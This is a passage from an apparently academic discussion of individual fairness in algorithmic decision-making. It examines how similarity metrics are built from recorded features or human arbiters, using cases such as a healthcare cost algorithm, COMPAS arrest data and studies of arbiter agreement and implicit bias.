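Dwork and colleagues can accept much of this criticism. In their 2012 paper, they ask society to supply the measure and do not claim to derive it from the idea of similarity. They mention that some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students, and say that a decision-maker could use a measure adjusted in this way. Fleisher's charge of circularity is therefore an objection to presenting similar treatment as a complete definition of fairness, but not to using it as a procedure for applying judgements people have already made. Fleisher calls this more modest role promising for tasks where a coherent measure exists.

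Social agreement does not guarantee a fair measure either. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, thinks that public revision of the measure, in the spirit of Rawls, keeps the definition from being circular. If everyone an algorithm will assess agrees on the measure, they have some reason to accept the results. But Cerbone warns designers against leaving the whole decision to society. A society could agree on the measure behind Discriminatory Admissions, especially if the students it harms had little say.

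Writing the measure down at least gives people something to dispute. For the two applicants from the same school, a published measure would show whether family wealth counts. An admissions officer who gives one of them a lower chance may be making the same moral assumption without stating it.

A measure can also be useful without covering every pair. A fairness graph could link the two applicants who differ only in wealth and leave Bridget and Claire unlinked. The system would then have to treat the linked pair alike, and nobody would have to weigh charity work against science prizes. Dwork and colleagues list several practices that their definition can forbid, including redlining, in which a business refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods, often because of who lives there. Fleisher adds the case of a university that vets its majority applicants carefully but fills the minority places at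 random. This is unfair to the strongest minority applicants, but a test of equal admission rates would miss it.

These protections also depend on the similarity measure. If the measure counts postcode as a relevant difference, redlining can satisfy individual fairness. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) proves that a system that predicts scores can be manipulated to satisfy individual fairness, and argues that the requirement is very weak for some choices of features and metric.

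### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Many researchers treat individual and group fairness as competing principles. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an employer whose model favours men when selecting candidates for interview. The employer adjusts the model, and a man who is not selected complains that women with very similar qualifications were. Individual fairness seems to support his complaint, while group fairness seems to support the adjustment.

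Binns argues that the conflict between individual and group fairness comes from unstated assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness. If women had fewer chances to gain the listed qualifications, a woman with a slightly weaker record may be the man's equal for this job, and a similarity measure that reflects this can support equalising the interview rates. If the employer thinks the records are a fair guide, the man's complaint is stronger and the case for equalising the rates is weaker. Both kinds of fairness can express the same egalitarian concern with removing the effects of luck.

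Dwork and colleagues give this a mathematical form by proving that individual fairness guarantees nearly equal average treatment of two groups if and only if the Earthmover distance between the groups is small. For groups of equal size, this is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing each member of one group with a different member of the other.

Suppose two white applicants have SAT scores of 1300 and 1400, two black applicants have 1150 and 1250, and a gap of 150 points counts as a distance of 0.3. If each white applicant is paired with a black applicant, the smallest possible average distance is 0.3, so the groups' average chances of admission may differ by up to 0.3. If the measure first adds 150 points to the black applicants' scores, as in Fleisher's comparison of 1400 with 1250, each applicant has a counterpart in the other group at distance 0, and the groups must have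 the same average chance. The choice of measure, which is a moral choice, therefore determines whether individual and group fairness conflict here.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) takes Binns to show that individual and group fairness are the same idea. That goes too far in practice, because a system can pass the test for one and fail the test for the other when the similarity measure is wrong. Fleisher and Binns both favour using the two together, and Fleisher notes that group statistics can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate.

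### How the objections bear on features and on people

Both sources require moral judgement, but this is easier to overlook with a formula. A lender that standardizes every recorded feature and computes cosines has decided what counts, and how much, perhaps without anyone asking whether the result is fair. A panel that judges whether two applicants deserve similar treatment has at least considered the moral question. But its reasons may stay hidden, whereas anyone can read the features and weights in a published formula.

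Incommensurable values are also a bigger problem for a formula than for human judges, because a formula returns a number for every pair, including Bridget and Claire. People can decline to answer if the question allows it, as it did when Jung, Kearns and colleagues offered their judges the option of "no constraint". A request for a distance between 0 and 1 does not allow it.

Binns raises a further problem, mainly for recorded features. Some people think justice requires judging each person as a unique individual. A model that generalises between people with the same features falls short of that ideal even if it satisfies individual fairness, and Binns concludes that individual fairness is a special case of group fairness. The applicants with an unexplained gap year are one such group. A person can tell them apart by asking about the gap, though no panel has time to learn everything about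 every applicant.

Fleisher's remaining argument weighs more heavily against human judgement: arbiters may share implicit biases, which adding more arbiters would not remove.

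## What recorded features leave out or distort

A formula can compare people only by their recorded features. Its scores can guide judgements of fairness only if those features include the ones that determine whether two people are alike for the task.

### Relevant qualities and recorded data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish two descriptions of the same people. The "construct space" contains the qualities the decision-maker would like to base the decision on, and the correct distances between people for that task. The "observed space" contains the data someone has collected. A university may want students with grit (perseverance towards a goal), but it cannot observe grit directly, so it has to rely on something like a self-report questionnaire. An employer who cares about knowledge of the job counts years of experience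 instead.

A recorded feature may be a noisy measure of one quality, a mixture of several, or unrelated to any of them, and some qualities may not be reflected in the data at all. Friedler and colleagues place the metric that Dwork and colleagues asked for in the construct space, the space of the qualities themselves. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are calculated from recorded features, in the observed space, so anyone who uses them as the metric assumes that the two spaces agree.

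Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get". Formally, the recorded distance between any two people is within a small amount, such as 0.01, of the true distance. If that holds, individual fairness works almost as intended. Two truly identical applicants are at most 0.01 apart in the records, so a rule that respects the recorded distances can treat them at most 0.01 differently. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that in lending, the assumption means accepting loan defaults as a good approximation of creditworthiness.

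The opposing assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups such as races or sexes have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so any large difference between them in the data must be a distortion. It can also express the moral view that groups may really differ in, say, academic achievement, but only because of circumstances such as poor local schools, which should not count against anyone in the decision.

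The two assumptions contradict each other whenever the data show a difference between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. In the COMPAS data, the rearrest rates of African-American and other defendants differ by 14 percentage points. Someone who believes that "what you see is what you get" attributes the whole gap to a difference in reoffending, while someone who believes that "we're all equal" attributes none of it to that. The data alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from a difference in reoffending.

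Friedler and colleagues conclude that if the records distort some groups relative to others, no decision rule based on those records can guarantee fairness. They exclude rules that never use some of the possible outcomes, such as a rule that refuses everyone. A particular rule may still treat similar people similarly, but showing this from the recorded data would require a further assumption.

### Missing information

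*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the system would base the benefit on a monthly income of £2,000. A claimant with the same salary but a different payday would have a recorded income of £1,000. The data contained the date and amount of each payment but not the month it was for, so two people with equal earnings could appear £1,000 apart.

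Missing information can also make different people look identical. If two applicants' records match on every feature, their distance is 0 under every formula, and the fairness rule requires that they be treated the same. The only remedy is to collect more information, such as the month a wage covers or the reason for a gap year. That is harder for a quality like grit, because the available evidence is mostly what applicants report about themselves.

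### Medical spending in place of medical need

Even a complete and accurate feature can measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. Algorithms of this type assess about 200 million people a year. This one used insurance records, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for a care program with dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

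Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The cause was lower spending on Black patients, which was $1,801 less per year than on white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers mention likely reasons for this, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They then simulated a selection in which sicker Black patients replaced healthier white ones until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

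The error was to treat cost as a measure of need. The program predicted costs well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so a check for racial bias in the cost predictions would have found almost none.

The defect in this case is in the outcome that the program predicts, but a similarity measure based on spending would have the same defect. If it matched patients by cost, it would tend to pair a Black patient with a white patient who was less ill, and it would put equally ill Black and white patients $1,801 apart on average.

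*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a parallel in hiring, where past salary is used as a proxy for the quality of an employee. Suppose an employer calculates the distance between two applicants by dividing their difference in experience by 10 years and their difference in past salary by $50,000, then averaging the results. Rosa and Karl are equally good candidates, and Leo is weaker. Rosa's last employer paid women less than men.

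| Applicant | Experience | Past salary | Distance from Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 6 years | $60,000 | 0 |
| Karl | 6 years | $80,000 | 0.20 |
| Leo | 5 years | $60,000 | 0.05 |

Under this measure, Rosa is four times as far from Karl, her equal, as from Leo, the weaker candidate. The employer could invite Karl to an interview with probability 0.90, Rosa with 0.70 and Leo with 0.65 without breaking the fairness rule. If the employer dropped salary and compared experience alone, the distance between Rosa and Karl would be 0, and the rule would require giving them the same chance. The earlier employer's discrimination has lowered Rosa's chance of an interview by up to 0.20, and an auditor who used the same distances would not detect it.

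### Arrests in place of offences

Police records usually omit offences that lead to no arrest. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that if police arrest members of one group more often for the same crime, that group's recorded rate of reoffending will be too high relative to the other's, even if both groups reoffend equally often.

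Suppose two men each commit four offences. Police in the first man's neighbourhood arrest him for three of them, and police in the second man's neighbourhood arrest him for one. A measure that counts arrests puts the first man closer to someone who committed three offences under constant police surveillance, and was arrested for each, than to the second man, who committed the same number of offences as he did. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) adds that criminal histories reflect plea bargaining, because pleading guilty is more likely to reduce a sentence than arguing innocence.

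Reports of child abuse have a similar problem. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) discusses a screening tool that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. People there call the child abuse hotline about non-white families at a much higher rate than about white families. Reported families then face closer scrutiny and more requirements. Some fail to meet those requirements, which seems to confirm the original suspicion and adds to their record.

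More data would not correct this kind of error, as Jacobs and Wallach explain using measurements of height. If a ruler is accurate on average, repeated measurements converge on a person's true height because the random errors cancel out. On dating websites, however, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, so the average of a million profiles would still overstate the height difference between men and women.

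### Proxies that remain after race is gone

Deleting race from a lender's records before computing distances may not prevent discrimination, because other features often reveal it. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that an address often predicts race with relatively high accuracy. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* notes that names can indicate gender or ethnicity. Decisions about places can also divide people by race even if nobody consults a record of their race. For example, the same work reports that when Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, the service area in some American cities left out postcodes where most residents were Black.

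Makhlouf and colleagues describe an older example from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which used records of earlier human decisions to build a program that screened applicants. Staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which were more common among people whose first language was not English, so the program associated birthplace and address with rejection. Non-native speakers' English later improved, but the program could still reject an excellent candidate because of their birthplace.

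A postcode can distort the measured similarity between two borrowers, as salary did for Rosa and Karl. Deleting the postcode helps if it has no bearing on repayment. But many useful features are related to race or sex to some degree, and Kusner and Loftus describe a hard choice between discarding all the data and keeping biased data. Makhlouf and colleagues would keep what they call explanatory variables, which are related to a protected attribute in a legitimate way. Their example is education, if it accounts for a difference in hiring rates between men and women. Someone who thinks women had unequal access to education would not consider that explanation legitimate, so it is impossible to determine from the records which proxies should stay.

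Deleting race can also prevent a correction. In Dwork and colleagues' example of gifted engineering and finance students, nobody could match the students correctly without knowing each student's group.

### How much a master's degree counts

Even if every feature were accurate and relevant, someone would still have to decide how much weight each one gets before a formula could measure similarity. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine three job applicants. The first has a bachelor's degree and the second has a master's degree, and both have one year of experience. Suppose the third has a bachelor's degree and three years of experience. If a master's degree is worth one year of work, the first applicant is closer to the second. If it is worth three years, the first applicant is closer to the third.

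Even with equal weights, how much each feature counts depends on how it is scaled. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example of a distance that averages the differences in education and experience, after dividing each by the largest difference in the data. In their table, one level of education adds 0.5 to the distance and one year of experience adds 0.25. The 0.25 implies a largest difference of two years in experience, but the six applicants they list differ by no more than one. If the largest difference came from these six, a year of experience would also add 0.5.

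That detail determines whether two applicants are treated fairly in the following example. A woman with one year of experience has a 0.3 predicted chance of being hired, while a man with the same education and two years of experience has a 0.7 chance. The gap of 0.4 breaks the fairness rule if a year of experience counts for 0.25, but satisfies it if a year counts for 0.5. As with the choice of units, a technical step has changed the weights without anyone discussing how much experience should count.

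Makhlouf and colleagues say that choosing the measure typically takes careful work by people with expertise in the field. For the master's degree, the company would need to know:

- which skills the job requires, and whether the degree teaches them or people learn them at work;
- whether a fifth year of experience adds as much as a first;
- how well past employees with each background performed, and whether their performance ratings were fair;
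- who could afford to take the degree, and whether the company should reward it if others could not.

A statistician could estimate only some of this from personnel files. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that race and gender bias affect supervisors' ratings, so someone who knows the workplace has to judge how far to trust them. That question is partly moral. A computed measure is subjective too, because people choose its features, units and weights. Applying the same choices to everyone makes the results consistent, but it also means that a bad choice affects every applicant.

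### Replies in defence of recorded features

Defenders of recorded features can point out that the decision model uses only those features. If two applicants have identical records, the model has to give them the same chance, even if a panel knows that one missed a year through illness and the other through suspension. This is a good reply where information is missing from the records.

This reply is weak where information is distorted. The model's inputs include Rosa's and Karl's different salaries, and a measure that places the two at distance 0 would prevent that difference from affecting the model's output. A better measure can therefore improve decisions even when the inputs stay the same. The reply also assumes that only the model influences the decision. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received further information about patients above the 55th percentile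 and considered whether to enrol them.

Another defence is that an auditor can find the errors in a published formula. The health case supports this. The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. But the audit succeeded because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the scores. It also required unusual access, since companies generally keep such programs and their data secret. A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, because patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true gap would be larger.

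*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) states that with real-world data, nobody knows the actual relationship between a proxy and what it stands for. Researchers can check whether several proxies agree, or whether a score predicts another outcome they trust. Agreement is reassuring only if the proxies do not share a bias. For instance, arrests and convictions could agree closely because most convictions begin with an arrest.

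The best argument for recorded features is that people can correct their distortions once they know about them. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace predicted cost with an index of predicted cost and predicted health. The excess of 48,772 conditions fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The new version used the same inputs and still excluded race, so the records already contained much of the necessary information.

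The researchers also trained three programs on the hospital's data, each to predict a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the program that predicted total costs, 21.0% under the one that predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The researchers consider all three targets defensible and say that developing better ones requires a deep understanding of medicine. Correcting the program therefore required the kind of expert judgement that a computed measure is supposed to make unnecessary.

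The correction also depended on having a second measure of health, and without one its size is uncertain. Even a known average correction can be wrong for individuals. Adding $1,801 to every Black patient's recorded spending would remove the average gap, but it would overstate the needs of those who already had good access to care and still understate the needs of those with the worst access.

For arrests, even the average is unknown, so the right adjustment to the COMPAS gap could be anything from zero to the full 14 points, or outside that range. Lahoti and colleagues in effect assumed that "we're all equal" when they matched defendants by rank within each racial group. An analyst who compares raw arrest counts makes the opposite assumption, often without stating it.

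## How far human judges agree and what biases they share

Human judges can correct some errors in the records, but they also make errors of their own. Random errors tend to cancel out when many people answer the same question. A bias that all the judges share does not, however many judges there are. If d is the true distance between two people, b is the shared bias and s is the typical random error of one judge, the average answer of n judges is

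d + b, give or take about s/√n.

Suppose the true distance between Ana and Ben is 0.10 and each of 25 arbiters is typically off by 0.05 at random. The random error in their average is about 0.01. But if every arbiter also distrusts Ben's neighbourhood and adds 0.15 for it, the average is about 0.25, and the lender may treat Ana and Ben that differently. Adding more arbiters with the same bias would make the average look more reliable without correcting it. If only half of the arbiters had the bias, the average would still be too high by 0.075, so a mixed panel helps only if its members have different biases.

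### Agreement about who is similar

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah measured how often people agree about similarity. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants from the COMPAS data. They saw each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, and said whether a risk assessment system should treat the pair similarly. The instructions defined "similarly situated" as comparable enough that significantly different risk scores would be unfair.

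Shah reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is how often two annotators gave the same answer, and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed if they had answered at random, in the same overall proportions of "yes" and "no". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.549 for one group of defendants and 0.512 for the other. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a kappa of 0.549 would mean two annotators agreed 77% of the time.

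Very different patterns of answers can produce that figure. The ten annotators might have split nine to one on about five-sixths of the pairs and eight to two on the rest, with a clear majority every time. Or they might have been unanimous on about 60% of the pairs and split five to five on the others, with no majority on those. Shah published summaries but not individual answers, so outsiders cannot tell which pattern is closer to the truth. Shah then built a measure from the majority votes and counted ties as "not similar", which gives the tied pairs less protection.

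Shah left race off the profile cards, but the task heading named the group, so the annotators knew each defendant's race. They never compared defendants of different races, and Lahoti and colleagues thought human judges were least reliable at such comparisons. Shah points out that rules within each group cannot prevent unfairness between groups. A tool could give everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1 without breaking any of those rules.

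### Agreement about acceptable gaps

Even people who agree that two defendants are similar may disagree about how far apart their risk scores can fairly be. Shah recruited 30 Black and 30 White respondents through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each respondent saw 200 pairs of defendants of their own race, with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the difference between the scores was acceptable. Shah told respondents that the two defendants in each pair were similar. For each respondent, Shah estimated the largest gap below which the respondent accepted at least 90% of the differences.

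| Respondents | Median largest gap | Range for the middle half | Differences accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.035 | 0.020 to 0.100 | 42% | 0.40 |
| White | 0.060 | 0.035 to 0.178 | 50% | 0.43 |

The medians differ by 0.025, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero, so Shah does not conclude that the two populations have different standards. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the two panels judged different defendants.

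Responses varied much more within each panel than between panels. The middle half of responses spanned 0.080 among Black respondents and 0.143 among White respondents, about three and six times the difference between the medians. Some of this variation may come from the instructions, since a respondent who privately thought two defendants dissimilar had a reason to accept a large gap. But if people have different standards, averaging their answers produces a compromise that few of them may hold, rather than a result closer to a true value.

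Shah trained a model to keep the scores of similar defendants within about 0.10 of each other. In 22% of similar pairs, the model exceeded stricter limits of 0.039 for one group and 0.063 for the other. Those limits came from the same respondents and are the gaps that a typical respondent was as likely to accept as to reject. Training the model to the stricter limits reduced the violations to 3% and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%.

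### How much the students' standards differed

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, by Jung, Kearns and colleagues, compared judges by how much accuracy a model would lose by following their answers. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the 43 undergraduates who had judged pairs of defendants, and required it to give similar predictions for the two defendants in each pair that the student had said should be treated alike. The students received no guidance about fairness, so they could ignore race or criminal history, for example, or discount the records of minority defendants because of heavier policing.

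For some students, the model could become much fairer by their own standard with only slightly more errors. For others, it could do no better than mixing the most accurate model's predictions with random guesses. The model usually made more errors when a student had matched more pairs (the correlation was 0.69), but which pairs the student matched also mattered. Among students who imposed about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points, within a full range of 32% for the most accurate model to 50% for the worst.

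These differences do not directly measure disagreement, because the students judged randomly chosen pairs and some students may have drawn harder ones. Jung and colleagues also combined all 1,432 constraints and found that roughly a quarter of them accounted for all the conflict with accuracy. Accuracy here means correctly predicting new arrests, so a constraint that lowers it may come from a careless answer or may correct for a distorted arrest record.

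### Judgements that no distance fits

One person's answers can also conflict with each other. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people often judge similarity by matching features, in ways that break the rules for a distance. A distance must be the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. We also say that a son resembles his father, and rarely the reverse. People usually compare the less prominent item to the more prominent one.

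Tversky's contrast model explains how this can happen. If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

θf(A and B) − αf(A only) − βf(B only),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is greater than β, the subject's own features reduce similarity more than the features of the item it is compared with.

Suppose two loan applicants' files share three features, and the short file has one feature of its own while the long file has seven. Each shared feature adds 1 to the similarity score, each feature found only in the file named first subtracts 0.8, and each feature found only in the other file subtracts 0.2. The similarity of the short file to the long one is then 3 − 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.8, but the similarity of the long file to the short one is 3 − 5.6 − 0.2 = −2.8. A panel might therefore answer differently depending on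 which applicant the question names first. Asking whether the two applicants deserve the same treatment avoids making either one the standard for the other.

People's judgements may also break the triangle inequality. In an example that Tversky takes from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close on the map, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Ilvento's method estimates the distance between two items as the difference between their distances from a representative, and its guarantee against large overestimates depends on the triangle inequality. If an arbiter set the distance at 0.1 for each similar pair and 0.9 for Jamaica and Russia, the method with Jamaica as the representative would put Cuba and Russia at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, eight times the arbiter's figure.

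Tversky found that a feature affects judged similarity more when it varies within the set people are judging. Two employed applicants may seem more alike in a pool that includes unemployed people than in one where everybody has a job. Judgements made in one pool may therefore not apply in another. Standardized features have the same weakness.

Tversky studied judgements of resemblance, and people may be more consistent when judging who deserves the same treatment. Tversky accepted that examples like Jamaica and Russia do not strictly refute the triangle inequality, but they are still a reason to check an arbiter's answers for consistency before fitting a distance to them. A fairness graph avoids the problem because links between pairs do not have to obey the triangle inequality.

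### Merging arbiters who disagree

Ilvento would be concerned about any panel that never disagreed, and lists several possible causes of serious disagreement:

- The arbiters know different things about the task or about different groups of people.
- Society has no settled view of who is similar for the task.
- The data are wrong or biased, or the screen presents them badly.

Arbiters who disagree because they know different things can share what they know. If the disagreement comes from faulty data, someone can correct the data. If society has no settled view, Ilvento suggests that a fair procedure may be preferable to a measure of fair outcomes. Asking about particular people gives the arbiters a specific case to discuss, which Ilvento hopes will produce agreement more often than arguing about general principles.

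For small disagreements, Ilvento proposes a rule called minmerge, which takes the smallest distance that any arbiter gives for a pair. Its opposite, maxmerge, takes the largest. The table compares both rules with the median and the average for three arbiters who put the distance between Ana and Ben at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60.

| Rule | Merged distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minmerge | 0.10 | The strictest arbiter sets the limit |
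| Median | 0.15 | The unusual answer has little influence, even if it is the only informed one |
| Average | 0.28 | The unusual answer pulls the result towards itself |
| Maxmerge | 0.60 | The most permissive arbiter sets the limit |

Minmerge guarantees that the lender respects every arbiter's limits. It also preserves an arbiter's knowledge that two people are more similar than they appear. For example, an arbiter who knows that researchers in programming languages collect fewer citations can assign a small distance between two equally good researchers, even if the others see a large difference. But minmerge discards knowledge that would increase the distance between people. If only one arbiter knows that an applicant missed a year because of a suspension, minmerge uses the others' smaller distances.

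Strict limits from different arbiters can also combine into a limit that none of them wanted. Suppose one arbiter puts Ana 0.1 from Ben, and the other puts Ben 0.1 from Dan. Both set all other distances at 0.5, so they agree that Ana and Dan are quite different. Minmerge keeps the two distances of 0.1, so the lender has to treat Ana and Dan within 0.2 of each other.

Shah calculates how much such combinations can force scores to change. Four people have scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 0.17 of each other, and the last two as well. A second requires the same of the middle two. Either standard alone can be met without changing any score by more than 0.08, but meeting both requires changing the first and last scores by 0.25. With n people, meeting several standards together can require a change up to n − 1 times as large as the most demanding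 one requires alone. If every permitted gap is at least 0.1, the change is at most 9 times as large.

Jung and colleagues do not require the judges to be consistent with each other. They weight each constraint by the share of judges who hold it and limit the weighted total of violations. A constraint that one judge in ten holds counts a tenth as much as a unanimous one. This prevents a single judge from dictating the result, but it also gives little weight to a judge who alone knew an important fact.

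Ilvento also suggests learning a separate measure from each arbiter and then merging the measures, so that an organisation can add or remove arbiters without starting again. But the arbiters may then no longer be able to divide the thousands of triplet queries among themselves.

### Implicit bias

Merging rules and larger panels deal with disagreement, so they cannot correct a bias that everyone on the panel shares. Fleisher makes this objection to human arbiters. Ilvento's arbiter has no explicit biases, but psychologists have collected evidence over five decades that people also have unconscious ones, including about race and gender. Fleisher argues that a large enough group will limit error, as supporters of arbiters expect, only if there is a fact about who is similar and people's answers scatter randomly around it. If the answers are skewed in one direction, the measure will be too.

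Fleisher compares this with economics, where models of rational choice ran into difficulty because people's mistakes were systematic. Researchers still debate how much implicit bias matters, and some attribute the evidence for it to explicit biases that people conceal. Fleisher points out that a concealed bias would distort a similarity measure just as much.

He does not conclude that researchers should stop asking people. Moral philosophers also rely on judgements about particular cases, and they test those judgements against general principles and theories. For similarity measures, he recommends adding group fairness checks, which are less prone to implicit bias but not immune to it.

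Ilvento proposes a way to look for bias in the answers themselves:

1. Ask the arbiter whether a sensitive attribute, such as race, should affect a particular judgement.
2. If the arbiter says no, give the same question to other arbiters, with as much of the sensitive information as possible removed or changed.
3. If their answers differ from the original, examine the case more closely.

Ilvento acknowledges that this is only a partial remedy. Removing every sign of race or gender from a file is probably impossible, and some fair comparisons may require that information, such as those that allow for unequal access to test preparation.

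A changed answer may also have nothing to do with race, because the second arbiter is a different person. If two annotators disagree about a quarter of the time when they see the same card, as Shah's may have, one changed answer is weak evidence of bias. It would take roughly 400 independent answers to each version of the questions to reliably detect a shift of 10 percentage points, say from 50% to 60% "similar". The check also misses biases that do not depend on the sensitive details. For example, arbiters who treat every arrest as proof of an offence will do so whether or not they know the defendant's race.

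### Race and perceptions of crime

Neighbourhood safety is a useful test of shared bias because researchers can compare people's judgements with other evidence. In *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, Quillian and Pager (2001) used surveys that asked residents of Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore about crime in their own neighbourhoods. They matched the answers with census data and police statistics, and also used the surveys to estimate how many residents had been victims of crime.

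In Chicago, residents perceived more crime where young Black men made up a larger share of the population. When that share was one standard deviation higher, perceived crime was 0.30 standard deviations higher. After Quillian and Pager adjusted for both measures of crime and for the neighbourhood's wealth and poverty, the difference was still 0.23, compared with only 0.09 for the police crime rate. Further adjustments for noise, insults in the street and the condition of buildings and lawns reduced the association somewhat but did not remove it.

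These adjustments may be incomplete. Police statistics omit unreported crime, and a survey can measure victimisation only roughly, so some of the association could reflect real crime that neither captured. *In the eye of the beholder* avoids this problem with an experiment that showed people the same neighbourhoods but randomly varied whether the residents they saw were White, Black or a mixture. Participants rated housing costs, upkeep, safety, the trend in house values and school quality. White participants who saw White residents gave higher ratings on four of these five qualities than those who saw Black residents, and ratings for mixed neighbourhoods fell in between. The design resembles Ilvento's check, with enough participants to separate the effect of race from ordinary disagreement.

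A racially mixed panel would reduce this bias only if some of its members did not share it, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release, Quillian described the finding as one about white perceptions. But in Chicago, the link between young Black men and perceived crime was as strong among Black respondents as among others, while in Seattle it almost disappeared among Black respondents. According to Newswise's *Perceptions of urban neighborhood disorder are a function of community race class*, Sampson and Raudenbush found that racial composition influenced Black residents' perceptions of disorder no less than White residents'. In every ethnic group they studied, the share of Black residents predicted perceived disorder better than the disorder researchers measured.

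Lahoti and colleagues built a fairness graph from residents' safety ratings of their own neighbourhoods. They expected residents to rate their own areas favourably, which would bias the graph towards African-American neighbourhoods. But if all residents overrate their areas by the same amount, the comparisons between areas do not change. Quillian and Pager also surveyed people about their own neighbourhoods, and their results suggest the opposite bias. A largely Black neighbourhood would get a lower rating than an equally safe white one, and the graph would link it to more dangerous white neighbourhoods.

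However, Quillian and Pager's surveys date from the late 1970s to 1994, and people who post reviews online may differ from people who answer surveys. The direction of any bias in the star ratings is therefore uncertain.

### Experts, lay people and those affected

Judges can also share an error because they all lack the same information. Ilvento gives the example of a student with an unexplained gap year. Everyone who sees only the student's application form might assume a suspension when the real reason was illness, and asking a hundred more people to read the same form would not correct the mistake.

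Ilvento would let arbiters request more information and record what they find for later comparisons. This is likely to be expensive, but Ilvento thinks it may be necessary for valid judgements. Annotators in Shah's study saw only a fixed profile card and could not request more information.

Experts can also know how the records came about. Lahoti and colleagues mention that US students can take the SAT several times and report only their best score, but have to pay for each attempt. Someone who knows this may treat a student's score as equal to a slightly higher one if the student could not afford another attempt. A lay person who sees only the scores would probably favour the higher one.

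Expertise does not make an arbiter consistent or unbiased. Ilvento suggests that an arbiter cannot hold a whole application in mind and probably compares applicants on a few intuitive qualities, such as talent and work ethic. These may be the right qualities, but they do not appear in the file, so the arbiter has to infer them, and stereotypes can influence the inference. An admissions officer may also have learned what a "good" applicant looks like from the university's past decisions, including its unfair ones.

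People affected by a decision know things that experts may miss. Someone who left school for a year to care for a parent knows what that demanded, and a former defendant may know why people plead guilty to offences they did not commit. Jung, Kearns and colleagues suggest that prison inmates would be suitable judges for the COMPAS data, but they found them difficult to reach and used undergraduates instead. Shah matched respondents to defendants by race, but the respondents may have had no experience of the courts.

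Judges with first-hand experience can also be biased. Quillian and Pager's respondents lived in the neighbourhoods they rated, but the racial composition of the area still influenced their answers. Affected people may also have a stake in the result, since an applicant could gain by helping to decide which applicants count as similar.

Lay people are the easiest to recruit, and their judgements may reflect the wider society's view of fairness. But they often lack the knowledge the task requires. The former jurors in the study by Wang and colleagues, for instance, were 62.4% accurate and disagreed widely about bail. Neither that study nor those by Shah and by Jung and colleagues compared experts, lay people and affected people on the same pairs, so they do not show how much expertise improves judgements of similarity.

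### Who should choose the arbiters

The choice of arbiters can determine the measure. Among Shah's White respondents, a quarter would accept gaps of no more than about 0.035 and another quarter would accept gaps of 0.178 or more. An organisation that picked its panel from the second group could allow gaps between similar defendants about five times as large as one that picked from the first, and both could truthfully say they had asked the public. Dwork and colleagues did not want the company making the decisions to write the metric, and the same concern applies to letting it choose the arbiters.

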